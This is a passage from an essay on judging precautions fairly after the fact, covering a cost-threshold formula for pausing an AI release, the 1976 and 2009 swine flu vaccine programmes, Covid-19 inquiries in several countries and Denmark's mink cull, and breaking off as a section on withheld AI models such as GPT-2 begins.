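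In practice, it is hard to know whether a rival's model is equivalent. It may be worse at the dangerous task, or have safeguards that outsiders cannot see. If the first company's delay gave software makers time to repair their products, the rival's release may have been harmless partly because of the delay. The three releases are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the same few criminal groups might try to misuse all three models. Good evidence from rivals may be an excellent reason to end the pause, but it does not make the decision to start it unsound, because the company did not have that evidence at the time.

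### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

The formula becomes awkward when the feared loss is very large. If the company in the example feared a loss of $20 trillion rather than $20 billion, its threshold would fall from 1.25% to 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. Some people fear that AI could kill everyone, and for a loss that large, even the faintest suspicion seems to justify any halt.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) criticises a similar way of thinking. The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that regulators should not wait for proof of harm before acting, and the European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration,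 which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, contains a stronger version that places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

Sunstein accepts that it often makes sense to spend money on preventing an unlikely disaster, but he argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation has risks of its own, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids regulating as well as not regulating. He writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". It seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, and concentrate on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies this to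 AI and concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI's harms or the loss of its benefits would be worse.

Sunstein's point can go into the formula, where it partly answers the objection about large losses. Suppose the pause itself adds a probability *q* of an equally large loss, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the lead. The pause is then worth taking only if

*pe* − *q* > *C*/*L*.

In the original example, *pe* is 4% and *C*/*L* is 1%, so the pause is a mistake if it adds more than three percentage points to the chance of a disaster elsewhere. As *L* grows, *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero and the test becomes whether *pe* is greater than *q*. An enormous loss therefore makes money almost irrelevant, but it does not settle whether to pause, because if both probabilities are around one in a million, nobody can tell which is larger. This reply fails when a pause carries no comparable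 danger. Anyone who accepts the formula must then either accept expensive precautions against very unlikely catastrophes or explain why the loss should count for less.

Proportionality gives some further protection because it requires comparing the pause with cheaper measures as well as with doing nothing. Suppose extra monitoring would cost $20 million and stop 60% of real dangers, while the pause would cost $180 million more and stop another 20%. The extra expense is worthwhile only if *p* is above $180 million ÷ (0.2 × $20 billion), or 4.5%. At 5%, the pause is still narrowly the better choice.

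Decision-makers should also state their probabilities, however rough. Anyone who orders the pause for its expected benefits is already assuming that *p* is at least 1.25%, and critics can reasonably ask why. Roulston and Smith similarly argue that a weather forecaster who issues a plain warning is making hidden assumptions about other people's costs and their patience with false alarms. A stated range may not settle whether to pause. If experts put *p* between 0.1% and 10%, the threshold lies inside the range, and the best use of the next week may be a test that narrows it.

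Finally, *C* must include everything the company and its users lose by waiting, and that loss grows with time. If each week costs $50 million, a four-week pause costs $200 million and has a threshold of 1.25%. If the same protection took a year, it would cost $2.6 billion and the threshold would be 16.25%. With an estimate of 5%, the company should begin the pause only if it expects to finish within 16 weeks.

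## What happened to officials who prepared for influenza pandemics that proved absent or mild?

Governments have twice bought vaccine for a whole population against an influenza pandemic that then failed to arrive or turned out mild, first in the United States in 1976 and then in Britain, France and several other countries in 2009. Of the people responsible, an American official lost his post and a French minister was ridiculed across the country, while British ministers received a favorable report.

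### Fort Dix and the decision of March 1976

In January 1976 recruits began falling ill at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu. The virus was related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Investigators eventually counted 13 sick men, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. By March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

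Neustadt and Fineberg reconstructed the events in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a report for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March 1976. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. They had a deadline because flu vaccine grows in hens' eggs, and the manufacturers, who had just finished the next winter's supply, needed to order more eggs within about two weeks.

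That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. After making it, the government could have stored it until the virus reappeared or started vaccinating people at once. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of continuing to prepare to vaccinate everyone, but nobody answered. The CDC's staff had already rejected storage because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics were ready.

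David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that presented everything as a single "go or no go" decision. He recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and injecting it within three months, at a cost of $134 million. Officials also described the risk with more certainty as the warning moved up the government. Sencer described the advisers' 2% to 20% chance as a "strong possibility". Two days later, with no new evidence, David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, told the budget director that projections showed the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

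Fear of later blame did much to push officials towards acting. A colleague warned Sencer how it would sound if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to bother. One of President Ford's aides called the memo "a gun to our head" because someone would leak it if Ford refused. Kamin and Rachlinski expect the courts to create the same pressure. CDC staff also foresaw being accused of crying wolf, but they were unwilling to put the agency's reputation ahead of preventing disease.

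On 24 March 1976, President Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to a mass vaccination program against swine flu. Nobody did, though one later regretted not saying that injections should wait for a real threat. Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### The halt, and Sencer's removal

Injections did not begin until 1 October, partly because the manufacturers would not release the vaccine until Congress had protected them from lawsuits. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died after visiting the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some of those vaccinated were bound to die soon afterwards. He was right, but his explanation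 would have been more convincing if he had given it in September, before the injections began.

A more serious problem appeared in November, when doctors in Minnesota reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Officials halted the programme on 16 December because they could not yet state the risk on a consent form. By then, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, and only one more person had caught swine flu without an obvious link to pigs. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome at about one in 105,000 and the risk of death at one in two million, which would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

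Califano took office in January 1977 and soon replaced Sencer. Sencer had been director for over ten years, the new administration wanted its own people, and officials thought that swine flu had reduced his effectiveness. Only the last of these reasons could count as hindsight punishment, and even that is debatable, since some of the damage came from how Sencer had made the swine flu decision. The department decided to replace him about a week before the news leaked on 7 February, during a public meeting about whether to release some of the stored vaccine. The two men talked in full view of the press at that meeting, and most observers concluded that Califano had sacked Sencer on the spot over swine flu. Ford lost the 1976 election, but swine flu had hardly featured in the campaign.

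### Re-evaluation points, and the case for waiting

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the programme in June 1977. It recommended that when the department has very little scientific data, it should "establish key points at which the program should be formally reevaluated". Sencer objected that officials had already done this in June, July and December.

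Neustadt and Fineberg think the first two of those reviews had nothing to check, because nobody had written down the assumptions behind the March decision. They list these assumptions in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, including that one dose per person would be enough, that private doctors would take part and that no new law on liability would be needed. As long as Ford's advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible, with a probability they called "unknown", he had no reason to change course.

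They wanted officials to separate the deadlines, publish their assumptions, and get an answer to Alexander's question before starting. Mass vaccination could have depended on a trigger everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted experts to state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. Sencer and his superior in Washington, Theodore Cooper, had been proud of refusing to give any.

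Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". They think a smaller programme would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned, so their criticism does not depend on hindsight. But their argument relies on sceptics who said afterwards that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak.

Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall the opposite fear, that the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise clinics. The programme's record partly supports them. In its best week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate 200 million would take 31 weeks. A visible epidemic would have brought out more volunteers and far more willing patients, so vaccination would probably have gone faster, but two months looks optimistic. The choice between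 storing the vaccine and injecting it was therefore closer than Neustadt and Fineberg suggest, though their complaint that officials never properly made that choice still stands.

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little, and that $137 million was small compared with the possible cost of a pandemic. They also argue that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. That is very likely true, but it also supports waiting to vaccinate people until the virus was spreading. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating is "worthy of serious question and debate", and that the programme became harder to change or stop once it was the president's own.

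Their article also shows how unreliable memory can be. They write that the CDC's presentation deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second fact in Sencer's memo, as Neustadt and Fineberg quote it, is that the new virus was related to the one that killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic. They also remember the memo's preferred option as the second of four, when it was the fourth. A reviewer who relied only on interviews would have misunderstood what the president's staff had read.

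The World Health Organization (WHO) considered the same evidence in the spring of 1976 and advised governments to watch for the virus rather than start mass vaccination. The virus's disappearance makes this advice look wise now, but it doesn't prove that the WHO was right or that Sencer was wrong. The better argument for waiting is that it kept more options open.

### Britain's review of 2009

In April 2009 a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The first reports from Mexico were alarming, with 149 deaths among 878 suspected cases, although laboratories had linked only 18 of the deaths to the virus. Britain had been preparing for years, and had stocks of antiviral drugs and contracts from 2007 that gave it first call on new vaccine from the manufacturers GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter. Ministers decided to buy enough vaccine for everyone. The pandemic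 proved mild for most people, though 457 people in Britain had died by March 2010.

The four British health ministers then asked Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, to review the response. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) called the response "proportionate and effective". The review team read over 700 documents, and Hine interviewed almost 100 people. Her terms of reference required her to judge the strategy "given the information and knowledge available at each stage", and she wrote that she felt a responsibility to use hindsight sparingly.

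The £1.2 billion in the headlines combines £655 million the government spent on preparing, including on stocks it could keep for a future pandemic, and £587 million it spent on the response itself. The original business case valued each life saved at £1.6 million. By that measure, the response would be worth its cost if it saved about 370 lives, and nobody knows whether it did. Hine rightly treated the spending as insurance instead.

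The lowest death toll in the national plan was 55,500. By a rough calculation, if the response could have prevented half of those deaths, it would have been worth about £44 billion, so spending £587 million made sense if the chance of such a pandemic was above 1.3%. On 19 May, scientific advisers still thought the virus might kill anywhere from 0.2% to 1.4% of those who caught it, probably towards the lower end, so nobody could have confidently put the chance of 55,500 deaths below 1.3%.

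This does not show that ministers were right to buy vaccine for 100% of the population rather than 45%, which was also under discussion. They made that choice on 11 May, before officials had set out the options in full. Some people told Hine that a smaller order would almost certainly have been enough and that Britain could have bought more later. She disagreed because she thought they overlooked how intense the pressure to supply enough vaccine would have been if the virus had become severe. She did not criticise the ministers' position, but she thought they should have had all the relevant facts before deciding.

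Hine was more critical of the planning. The national plan was designed for a severe bird flu, and some of those she interviewed felt that officials had fitted the response to the plan rather than to the virus. She recommended that ministers decide early and consciously whether to prepare for the worst case or the most likely one. The published "reasonable worst case" also combined a pessimistic value for every factor. If five independent factors each have a one in ten chance of being that bad, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. Real factors are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but still lower than the chance of any one factor being that bad. In July 2009 this method produced a figure of 65,000 deaths, which many people took for a forecast. Hine also found no clear record of why the government had decided to buy antivirals for 80% of the population.

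Her best-known criticism concerned break clauses, which let a buyer cancel the rest of an order, usually by paying the supplier's reasonable costs. The 2007 contracts had none. Baxter agreed to one in 2009, and the government used it that December, but GSK refused. According to BBC News' *Swine flu vaccine contracts 'lacked get out clauses'* (2010), the company did not think it "ethical" to let one country cancel while others were getting less vaccine than they had asked for. Britain eventually negotiated its GSK order down from 90 million doses to just under 35 million, but BBC News reported that more than 30 million doses were probably left over.

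A break clause is an exit condition in a contract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government orders £500 million of vaccine, with a 10% chance of needing all of it and a 90% chance of being able to cancel 60%. The clause would save £300 million if the government cancelled, or £270 million on average, so the government should be willing to pay up to £270 million extra for it. The clause would also help the minister afterwards, since critics would have less unused vaccine to point to.

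An obvious weakness of the review is that ministers commissioned it and most of the people Hine interviewed had taken part in the response or advised on it. But she also spoke to Paul Flynn, a Labour MP who had reached a very different conclusion.

### The accusations against the World Health Organization

Flynn had written a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. In June 2010 the assembly adopted a resolution based on the report. In the resolution, the assembly accused WHO and national authorities of wasting large sums of public money and frightening people without good reason, and complained of secrecy and possible influence by drug companies.

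The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a medical journal, that scientists who had helped WHO prepare its guidance on pandemics had also done paid work for companies that stood to gain from that guidance. WHO had not published these interests. It was also keeping secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic, and said this was to protect them from outside pressure.

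WHO had meanwhile asked an independent committee to review its performance. Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 programme, chaired it. In 2011 the committee reported finding no evidence of wrongdoing, and said that critics had produced no direct evidence that commercial interests had affected WHO's decisions. It did fault WHO for its secrecy and for having no clear measure of how severe a pandemic was.

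Under WHO's rules, as Hine describes them, the highest alert level depended on how widely a virus was spreading between people in different regions of the world, regardless of how many it killed. WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 June 2009 was therefore correct under those rules. But it also triggered the British vaccine contracts, which officials had designed with a much deadlier virus in mind. Critics who thought WHO had exaggerated were often really objecting to this link, which governments had written into their own contracts.

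The undisclosed payments deserved criticism regardless of how severe the pandemic turned out to be. They gave outsiders a reason to examine the advice more closely, but they did not show that it was wrong.

### Roselyne Bachelot's vaccines

France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, roughly two for everyone who might want them. Fewer than six million people came forward. The government had used special vaccination centres instead of family doctors, which Hine contrasted with Britain's calmer campaign through general practitioners. In January 2010 Bachelot cancelled 50 million doses. Comedians and newspapers mocked her for months, and both houses of parliament held inquiries. The Senate's inquiry criticised contracts that had left the state little room to reduce its order.

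Some of the surplus came from caution that was reasonable at the time. Scientists expected everyone to need two doses until trial results in October 2009 showed that one was enough for most people. A government that followed the best advice in June and ordered two doses per person would have had nearly twice as much vaccine as it needed, even if everyone had been vaccinated.

In the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 reached France and hospitals ran short of masks, commentators who remembered the jokes began to praise Bachelot's foresight. That July she returned to government as culture minister. The praise was partly fair, since France had also held a large stock of masks when she was health minister. But people learned nothing from Covid-19 about how many doses of flu vaccine France should have bought in 2009, so praising that purchase was probably as much a case of outcome bias as ridiculing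 it had been.

### Did the criticism weaken later preparation?

Many people in France blamed the mask shortage on the ridicule of Bachelot. The state had about a billion surgical masks around 2009 and little more than 100 million in early 2020. Ministers who had seen how Bachelot was treated could plausibly have been reluctant to spend money on stocks that might never be used. Other explanations are that budgets were tight after the financial crisis, that the government moved responsibility for some masks to employers, and that officials learned in 2018 that much of the old stock was unusable and replaced only a small part of it. Nobody has shown how much of the decline came from fear of ridicule.

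The other two countries offer little support for the claim. In the United States, Neustadt and Fineberg observed that the 1976 programme had made a permanent federal scheme for vaccinating high-risk groups more likely. They feared that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new, but that was a prediction. Britain had the most lenient review, yet the official Covid-19 inquiry still found serious failings in the country's preparations. A fair verdict on one precaution may help protect later ones, but it is clearly not enough.

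### Why some verdicts were harsher than others

Sencer's programme had identifiable victims, and television crews could film people paralysed after vaccination, whereas the British and French programmes mostly left behind unused vaccine. The pandemic the British prepared for also did occur, killing 457 people in the UK, while the 1976 virus disappeared. Both differences became known only after officials had made their decisions.

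Other differences were visible at the time. British ministers were following a plan that the government had published and rehearsed, and their advisers' uncertainty was on record. Sencer improvised a programme in days and hid the uncertainty to win support for the programme. The reviewers' instructions also mattered. Hine had to judge decisions by what people knew at each stage, but the Council of Europe's politicians did not. With only a handful of cases, nobody can tell which of these differences counted most.

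Reviewers who had been given careful instructions still criticized officials. Hine objected to the missing break clauses, which officials could have sought in 2007, and Neustadt and Fineberg built much of their case on a question that Alexander had asked before anyone received an injection. The complaint about millions of leftover doses, by contrast, relies on hindsight, because nobody could have known in June 2009 how many there would be.

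## How did Covid-19 inquiries deal with hindsight?

The Covid-19 inquiries had to decide whether governments had acted too late, gone too far or kept measures in place too long. Because Covid-19 killed millions of people, the inquiries could not claim that governments had prepared for a minor threat, as critics did after the swine flu outbreaks of 1976 and 2009.

### Britain's verdict of "too little, too late"

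Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its second report covers decisions by the British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments between January 2020 and May 2022. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on its publication in November 2025, Hallett did not use the word "hindsight", but her standard was close to the one Hine applied to swine flu. She set out to assess whether decisions were "reasonable and made on the best available information". She said that ministers had worked under extreme pressure and at first without good data, and that "one must therefore put the decisions into proper context". She still summed up the response as "too little, too late".

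Hallett based her argument about the spring of 2020 on what ministers had already heard. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. Hallett thought they should have sped up once scientists realised that it had spread beyond China and was causing more serious illness than Chinese figures showed, and she called February "a lost month". By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. The British government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett rejected the criticism that this lockdown was wrong, because she thought ministers had no choice by then. But she also thought that their own delays had put them in that position, and that earlier, lighter restrictions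 might have shortened the lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

Her criticism of governments' decisions in the autumn is easier to defend, because a reviewer can compare those decisions with the advice governments had received at the time, without knowing how many people later died. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but it waited until 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak". Advisers told ministers in Northern Ireland that they needed six weeks of restrictions, but the ministers chose four.

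Hallett was less convincing when she called the arrival of Alpha, a more transmissible variant, "entirely foreseeable". People who already know an outcome tend to call it foreseeable. Scientists could foresee that such a variant might appear, but it was much harder to predict that one would spread from Kent just before Christmas. Her stronger point was that governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases were already rising fast.

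Hallett also criticised governments for a gamble that mostly turned out well. When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, it proved less severe than earlier variants and the vaccines still gave good protection, although more than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 in the UK between that November and the following June. Hallett said that if Omicron had been more severe or the vaccines less effective, the consequences would have been disastrous, and that governments had no detailed plans for that possibility. She treated Omicron as a near miss, whereas most people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments gave the lucky manager credit.

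### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known claim is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The 48% figure came from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's evidence and from a paper he co-authored, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*.

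Their model divided the population of each English health region by age, with separate groups for care homes. Simulated people caught the virus, became infectious, and then recovered, went to hospital or died. The researchers adjusted the model until it reproduced the real figures for deaths, hospital patients and positive tests in 2020, and then reran it with different lockdown dates. Because each infected person was infecting several others in early March, a few days made a large difference:

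| Start of the lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The first two rows differ by 23,000. Using the ends of the range instead gives a difference of about 10,000 to 33,000, and even that assumes the model's structure is right. The count also stops in July, so it leaves out the second wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have made that wave larger unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner.

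The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the figure. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* called this wording overconfident. It also raised a second problem, which matters more here. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario started both the voluntary measures and the compulsory lockdown a week earlier. The 23,000 figure therefore assumes that Britain began distancing on 9 March and locked down on 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March without any measures before it would presumably have saved fewer people.

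That affects how the figure can be used to assign blame. The scenario begins on 9 March, four days before the date by which the inquiry itself says the true number of cases had become clear. Some of the 23,000 deaths therefore resulted from not acting on evidence that ministers did not yet have. Hallett could reply that the February warnings were enough to justify voluntary measures by 9 March, and she may well be right, but that argument would depend on the evidence from February, and the death toll would not strengthen it.

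Ben Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive", and noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He added that Hallett based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence she heard, not on one model. This is a fair defence of the conclusion, but it makes the number look like an illustration. Two long-standing critics of lockdowns, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, had made the same complaint about certainty, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. The regulator largely agreed with them about the wording but did not question the inquiry's conclusions.

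In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the 2020 version of the model. In the original, the rate at which people infected each other could change course only on 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and interventions. These included 16 and 23 March but not 20 March, when schools and pubs closed. Wood and Wit let the data determine how this rate changed over time and corrected some assumptions about how quickly people fell ill. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before 23 March. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to estimate how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date.

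They do not claim that lockdowns had no effect, and their result relies on much of the same model, which ignores infections caught in hospital. If they are right, the lockdown of 23 March was at least partly unneeded, because milder measures had already turned the epidemic around. The decision was still sound, because deaths follow infections by weeks and nobody in Downing Street could have seen that infections were already falling. Their result would also support Hallett's suggestion that lighter restrictions might have been enough if they had come sooner, but it would remove the basis for her most famous number.

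### The costs of lockdown, and the missing records

Hallett found that no government had looked seriously enough at what a lockdown would do to jobs, schooling and mental health. Officials had ways of assessing such effects, but these were "largely applied retrospectively", according to the summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Scotland had the best-designed scheme. From April 2020 its cabinet weighed "four harms": direct harm from the virus, other harm to health, harm to society and harm to the economy. But the group meant to discuss them did not meet until 24 October, which Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, says was "too late". She recommended that each government agree in advance on a framework for identifying who is most at risk from a disease and who is most likely to suffer from the response to it.

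A critic in UnHerd (2025) called it "inexcusable" that the inquiry had left out published studies comparing the costs and benefits of lockdowns, most of which, the critic said, found that the costs were far larger. The complaint is partly fair, because Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have started earlier without estimating its cost. But those studies need a counterfactual too. Wood and Wit cite an estimate that an epidemic with minimal restrictions would have cost Britain about three million years of life. Preventing all of that loss would be worth £90 billion at £30,000 per year of life, roughly the most that the health service then usually paid for a new drug, and the whole economic slump cost far more. But using that comparison against the lockdown requires estimating how much of the slump the lockdown caused and how much would have happened anyway as frightened people stayed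 at home, which is at least as hard as estimating the deaths.

Missing records made the inquiry's work harder. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, made decisions with a small group in "gold command" meetings, and the full cabinet approved them later. Nobody took minutes of the gold command meetings, so the inquiry found it "difficult to understand the nature and extent of the discussions", according to Cobham's *Covid inquiry latest*. Sturgeon had also deleted her WhatsApp messages. Technicians could not recover about 5,000 messages from the phone that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had used in the first half of 2020. In 2023 the British government went to court to avoid handing over other messages unedited, and lost.

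A reviewer who cannot find out which options ministers considered must rely mostly on how things turned out and what the ministers now say they were thinking. Yet none of the six recommendations that the inquiry highlighted in its summary is about recording decisions as they are made. One of the six would put time limits on emergency powers and require regular reports on their use. That would have helped in March 2020, when none of the four governments had a plan for when or how the lockdown would end.

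### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had long periods with no virus in circulation. Knock and colleagues estimated England's first-wave death rate at about 86 per 100,000 people. At that rate, New Zealand would have had about 4,400 deaths by July 2020, but it had 22. A remote country would probably have done better than England anyway, but the comparison gives an idea of how much harm New Zealand's inquiry could not observe because it never happened.

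That inquiry, a royal commission, had two phases. The first reported in November 2024. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles read it as finding that New Zealand had better health and economic results than most other rich countries and spent less time in lockdown than many. By then a new government was in power. Van Velden and Brown recall in *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report* that its coalition agreements had promised a wider inquiry. The second phase, which covered February 2021 to October 2022, had new commissioners and broader terms of reference.

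The second report, published in March 2026, was more critical. According to Brown's *COVID-19 Inquiry Released*, it found that restrictions were balanced at first but later went beyond public health advice. The main example is Auckland's lockdown, which lasted from August 2021 until early December, although the cabinet had options for ending it sooner. Newstalk ZB's *Covid-19 inquiry commission criticises length of Auckland lockdown and government spending* reports that the Treasury had warned that a longer lockdown would delay the economic recovery. RNZ (2026) adds that the health ministry had received advice against requiring two vaccine doses for people aged 12 to 17, because of a risk of heart inflammation, but that the requirement continued.

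Simeon Brown, the health minister, belongs to the government that replaced the one under review, so his choice of findings deserves some suspicion. Hunt (2026), in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government’s response slow, but balanced*, gave a milder reading of the same document, in which decisions were considered and appropriate but the response lagged in places. Still, the complaints about Auckland and the teenagers hold up well against a charge of hindsight, because they compare decisions with advice available at the time. They describe a precaution that continued after much of the reason for it had gone.

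Beehive's *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), a government press release, says that pandemic spending drove up house prices and left the country less able to deal with the next shock. But in early 2020 many economists expected house prices to fall, so spending heavily that spring could have been sound despite the boom that followed. A fair criticism would have to start from the date when officials could see prices rising.

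The British and New Zealand inquiries both judged ministers against expert advice. They faulted British ministers for doing less than scientists recommended and New Zealand ministers for doing more. This standard protects decision-makers from hindsight because the advice shows what experts recommended at the time. But ministers are supposed to weigh things that epidemiologists do not, and if departing from advice always counts as a fault, the safest course for ministers is to follow it even when it is bad. It would be better to judge ministers on whether they gave a reason for departing from the advice when they did so. New Zealand's government seems to have accepted part of this argument, as Chris Lynch Media's *Government response to Covid19 investigation* reports that it has promised to show the public the advice within five days next time.

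Australia's inquiry, which a panel led by the former senior official Robyn Kruk completed in October 2024, could not examine decisions that the states had made alone. This excluded much of what people were angriest about, including Melbourne's lockdowns, which totalled more than 260 days. The panel credited the early border closure and other fast decisions with saving lives. It also found that trust in government had fallen so far that many Australians would probably refuse to accept such measures again, partly because governments had not explained the evidence for them. The cost of a precaution, *C*, should include this loss of trust as well as the money spent. Roulston and Smith's villagers also lost trust in the shepherd boy's warnings, but in Australia trust fell even though the threat was real.

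### Denmark's mink

In the autumn of 2020 Denmark had around 15 million mink on more than a thousand fur farms. Covid-19 had reached over 200 of the farms and was passing from mink back to people. Scientists at the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's infectious disease institute, worried most about a variant called Cluster 5, which they had found in 12 people. It had several changes in the spike protein, which the vaccines in development targeted, and early laboratory tests suggested that antibodies from recovered patients worked less well against it. On 3 November the institute warned that continued mink farming was a serious risk to public health and might undermine vaccines. The next day the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that all the country's mink had to be killed.

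The government had no legal power to order this, because it could cull only infected herds and herds close to them. The police nevertheless phoned farmers and told them to comply. Ministers admitted the mistake within days, and the food minister, Mogens Jensen, resigned on 18 November. The next day, the health ministry announced that Cluster 5 had probably died out, since nobody had detected it after mid-September. Parliament supplied a legal basis in December, when nearly all the mink were already dead. In January 2021, a majority of parties agreed on compensation of up to about 19 billion kroner (roughly $3 billion).

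A commission of inquiry reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements to the public were grossly misleading, because she had presented the cull as an order that farmers had to obey, but that she had not known there was no legal basis for it. It also criticised several senior officials. The commission did not have her text messages because she and some close aides had set their phones to delete messages after 30 days, and technicians failed to recover them. Parliament reprimanded Frederiksen, and her most senior official received a formal warning. A party that had kept her minority government in power then forced an early election in November 2022. Her Social Democrats got their best result in two decades, and she remained prime minister.

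Official criticism of Denmark's mink cull was almost entirely about the legality of the order and what the government said about it, although people often cite the cull as a precaution that ruined those who ordered it. Both faults would have been just as serious if the Cluster 5 variant had spread across Europe. A regulator that switched off an AI service without the legal power to do so would likewise be at fault, however real the danger.

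The commission largely left aside whether the cull was sound. The disappearance of Cluster 5 doesn't settle that question, because the institute was also worried about new variants that might develop in so many infected animals. Suppose a vaccine-resistant strain would have cost Denmark 230 billion kroner, about a tenth of its yearly national income. A cull that cost 19 billion and reliably prevented this would be worth it if the chance of such a strain was above about 8%, or much less if other countries' losses counted. The government published no estimate of that chance. Critics could also fairly have asked on 4 November why nobody had found Cluster 5 in the previous seven weeks, and whether killing only the infected herds and their neighbours, which was legal, would have removed most of the risk.

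### Late after disasters, excessive after successes?

Judging by the headlines, Covid-19 inquiries seem to blame governments for acting too late where many people died and for going too far where few did, though the details fit this pattern less well.

| Decision | What followed | Main criticism | Does the criticism depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, March 2020 | About 48,600 deaths in England by July | Locked down a week late | Partly |
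| UK, autumn 2020 | A large second wave | Did less than advisers recommended | No |
| UK, late 2021 | A milder variant | Took a gamble without a plan | No |
| New Zealand, late 2021 | Few deaths | Kept Auckland locked down longer than advised | No |
| Denmark, November 2020 | The variant disappeared | Acted without legal power and misled the public | No |

The main pattern in the inquiries' findings would appear even if every inquiry were perfectly fair, because countries that lost many people early on probably did act late, and only a country that had kept the virus out could keep strict measures for too long afterwards. Detecting hindsight bias would require comparing similar decisions that turned out differently, and such cases are rare among real countries.

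A few findings go against the pattern. Hallett criticised the response to Omicron although the worst did not happen, and New Zealand's commission accepted the early restrictions although hardly anyone had died. Sweden had many more early deaths than its Nordic neighbours. Its commission reported in 2022 that the government should have acted sooner and more forcefully in the first weeks, but it endorsed the basic choice to rely mostly on voluntary measures, which a verdict based on outcomes alone would have rejected.

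None of these inquiries could dismiss or fine anyone, and the penalties that did follow don't fit the pattern of hindsight punishment either. Johnson had left office over other scandals three years before Hallett reported. Jensen resigned over an unlawful order before anyone knew that the variant had died out.

Hindsight may have had more influence on which questions governments chose to ask. The second phase of New Zealand's inquiry covered events from February 2021 onward, after the country's greatest success, so it had much more opportunity to find excess than to credit the early precautions. A new government had widened the inquiry, knowing how the pandemic had turned out and who had been in charge.

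## How were withheld and restricted AI models judged later?

No public inquiry has yet examined a company's decision to withhold an AI model. Journalists, security researchers, rivals and bloggers have judged these decisions instead, often within days and without any power to demand documents. They have sometimes been able to check whether a model was as capable as its developer claimed, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone would have used it to do harm.

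### GPT-2

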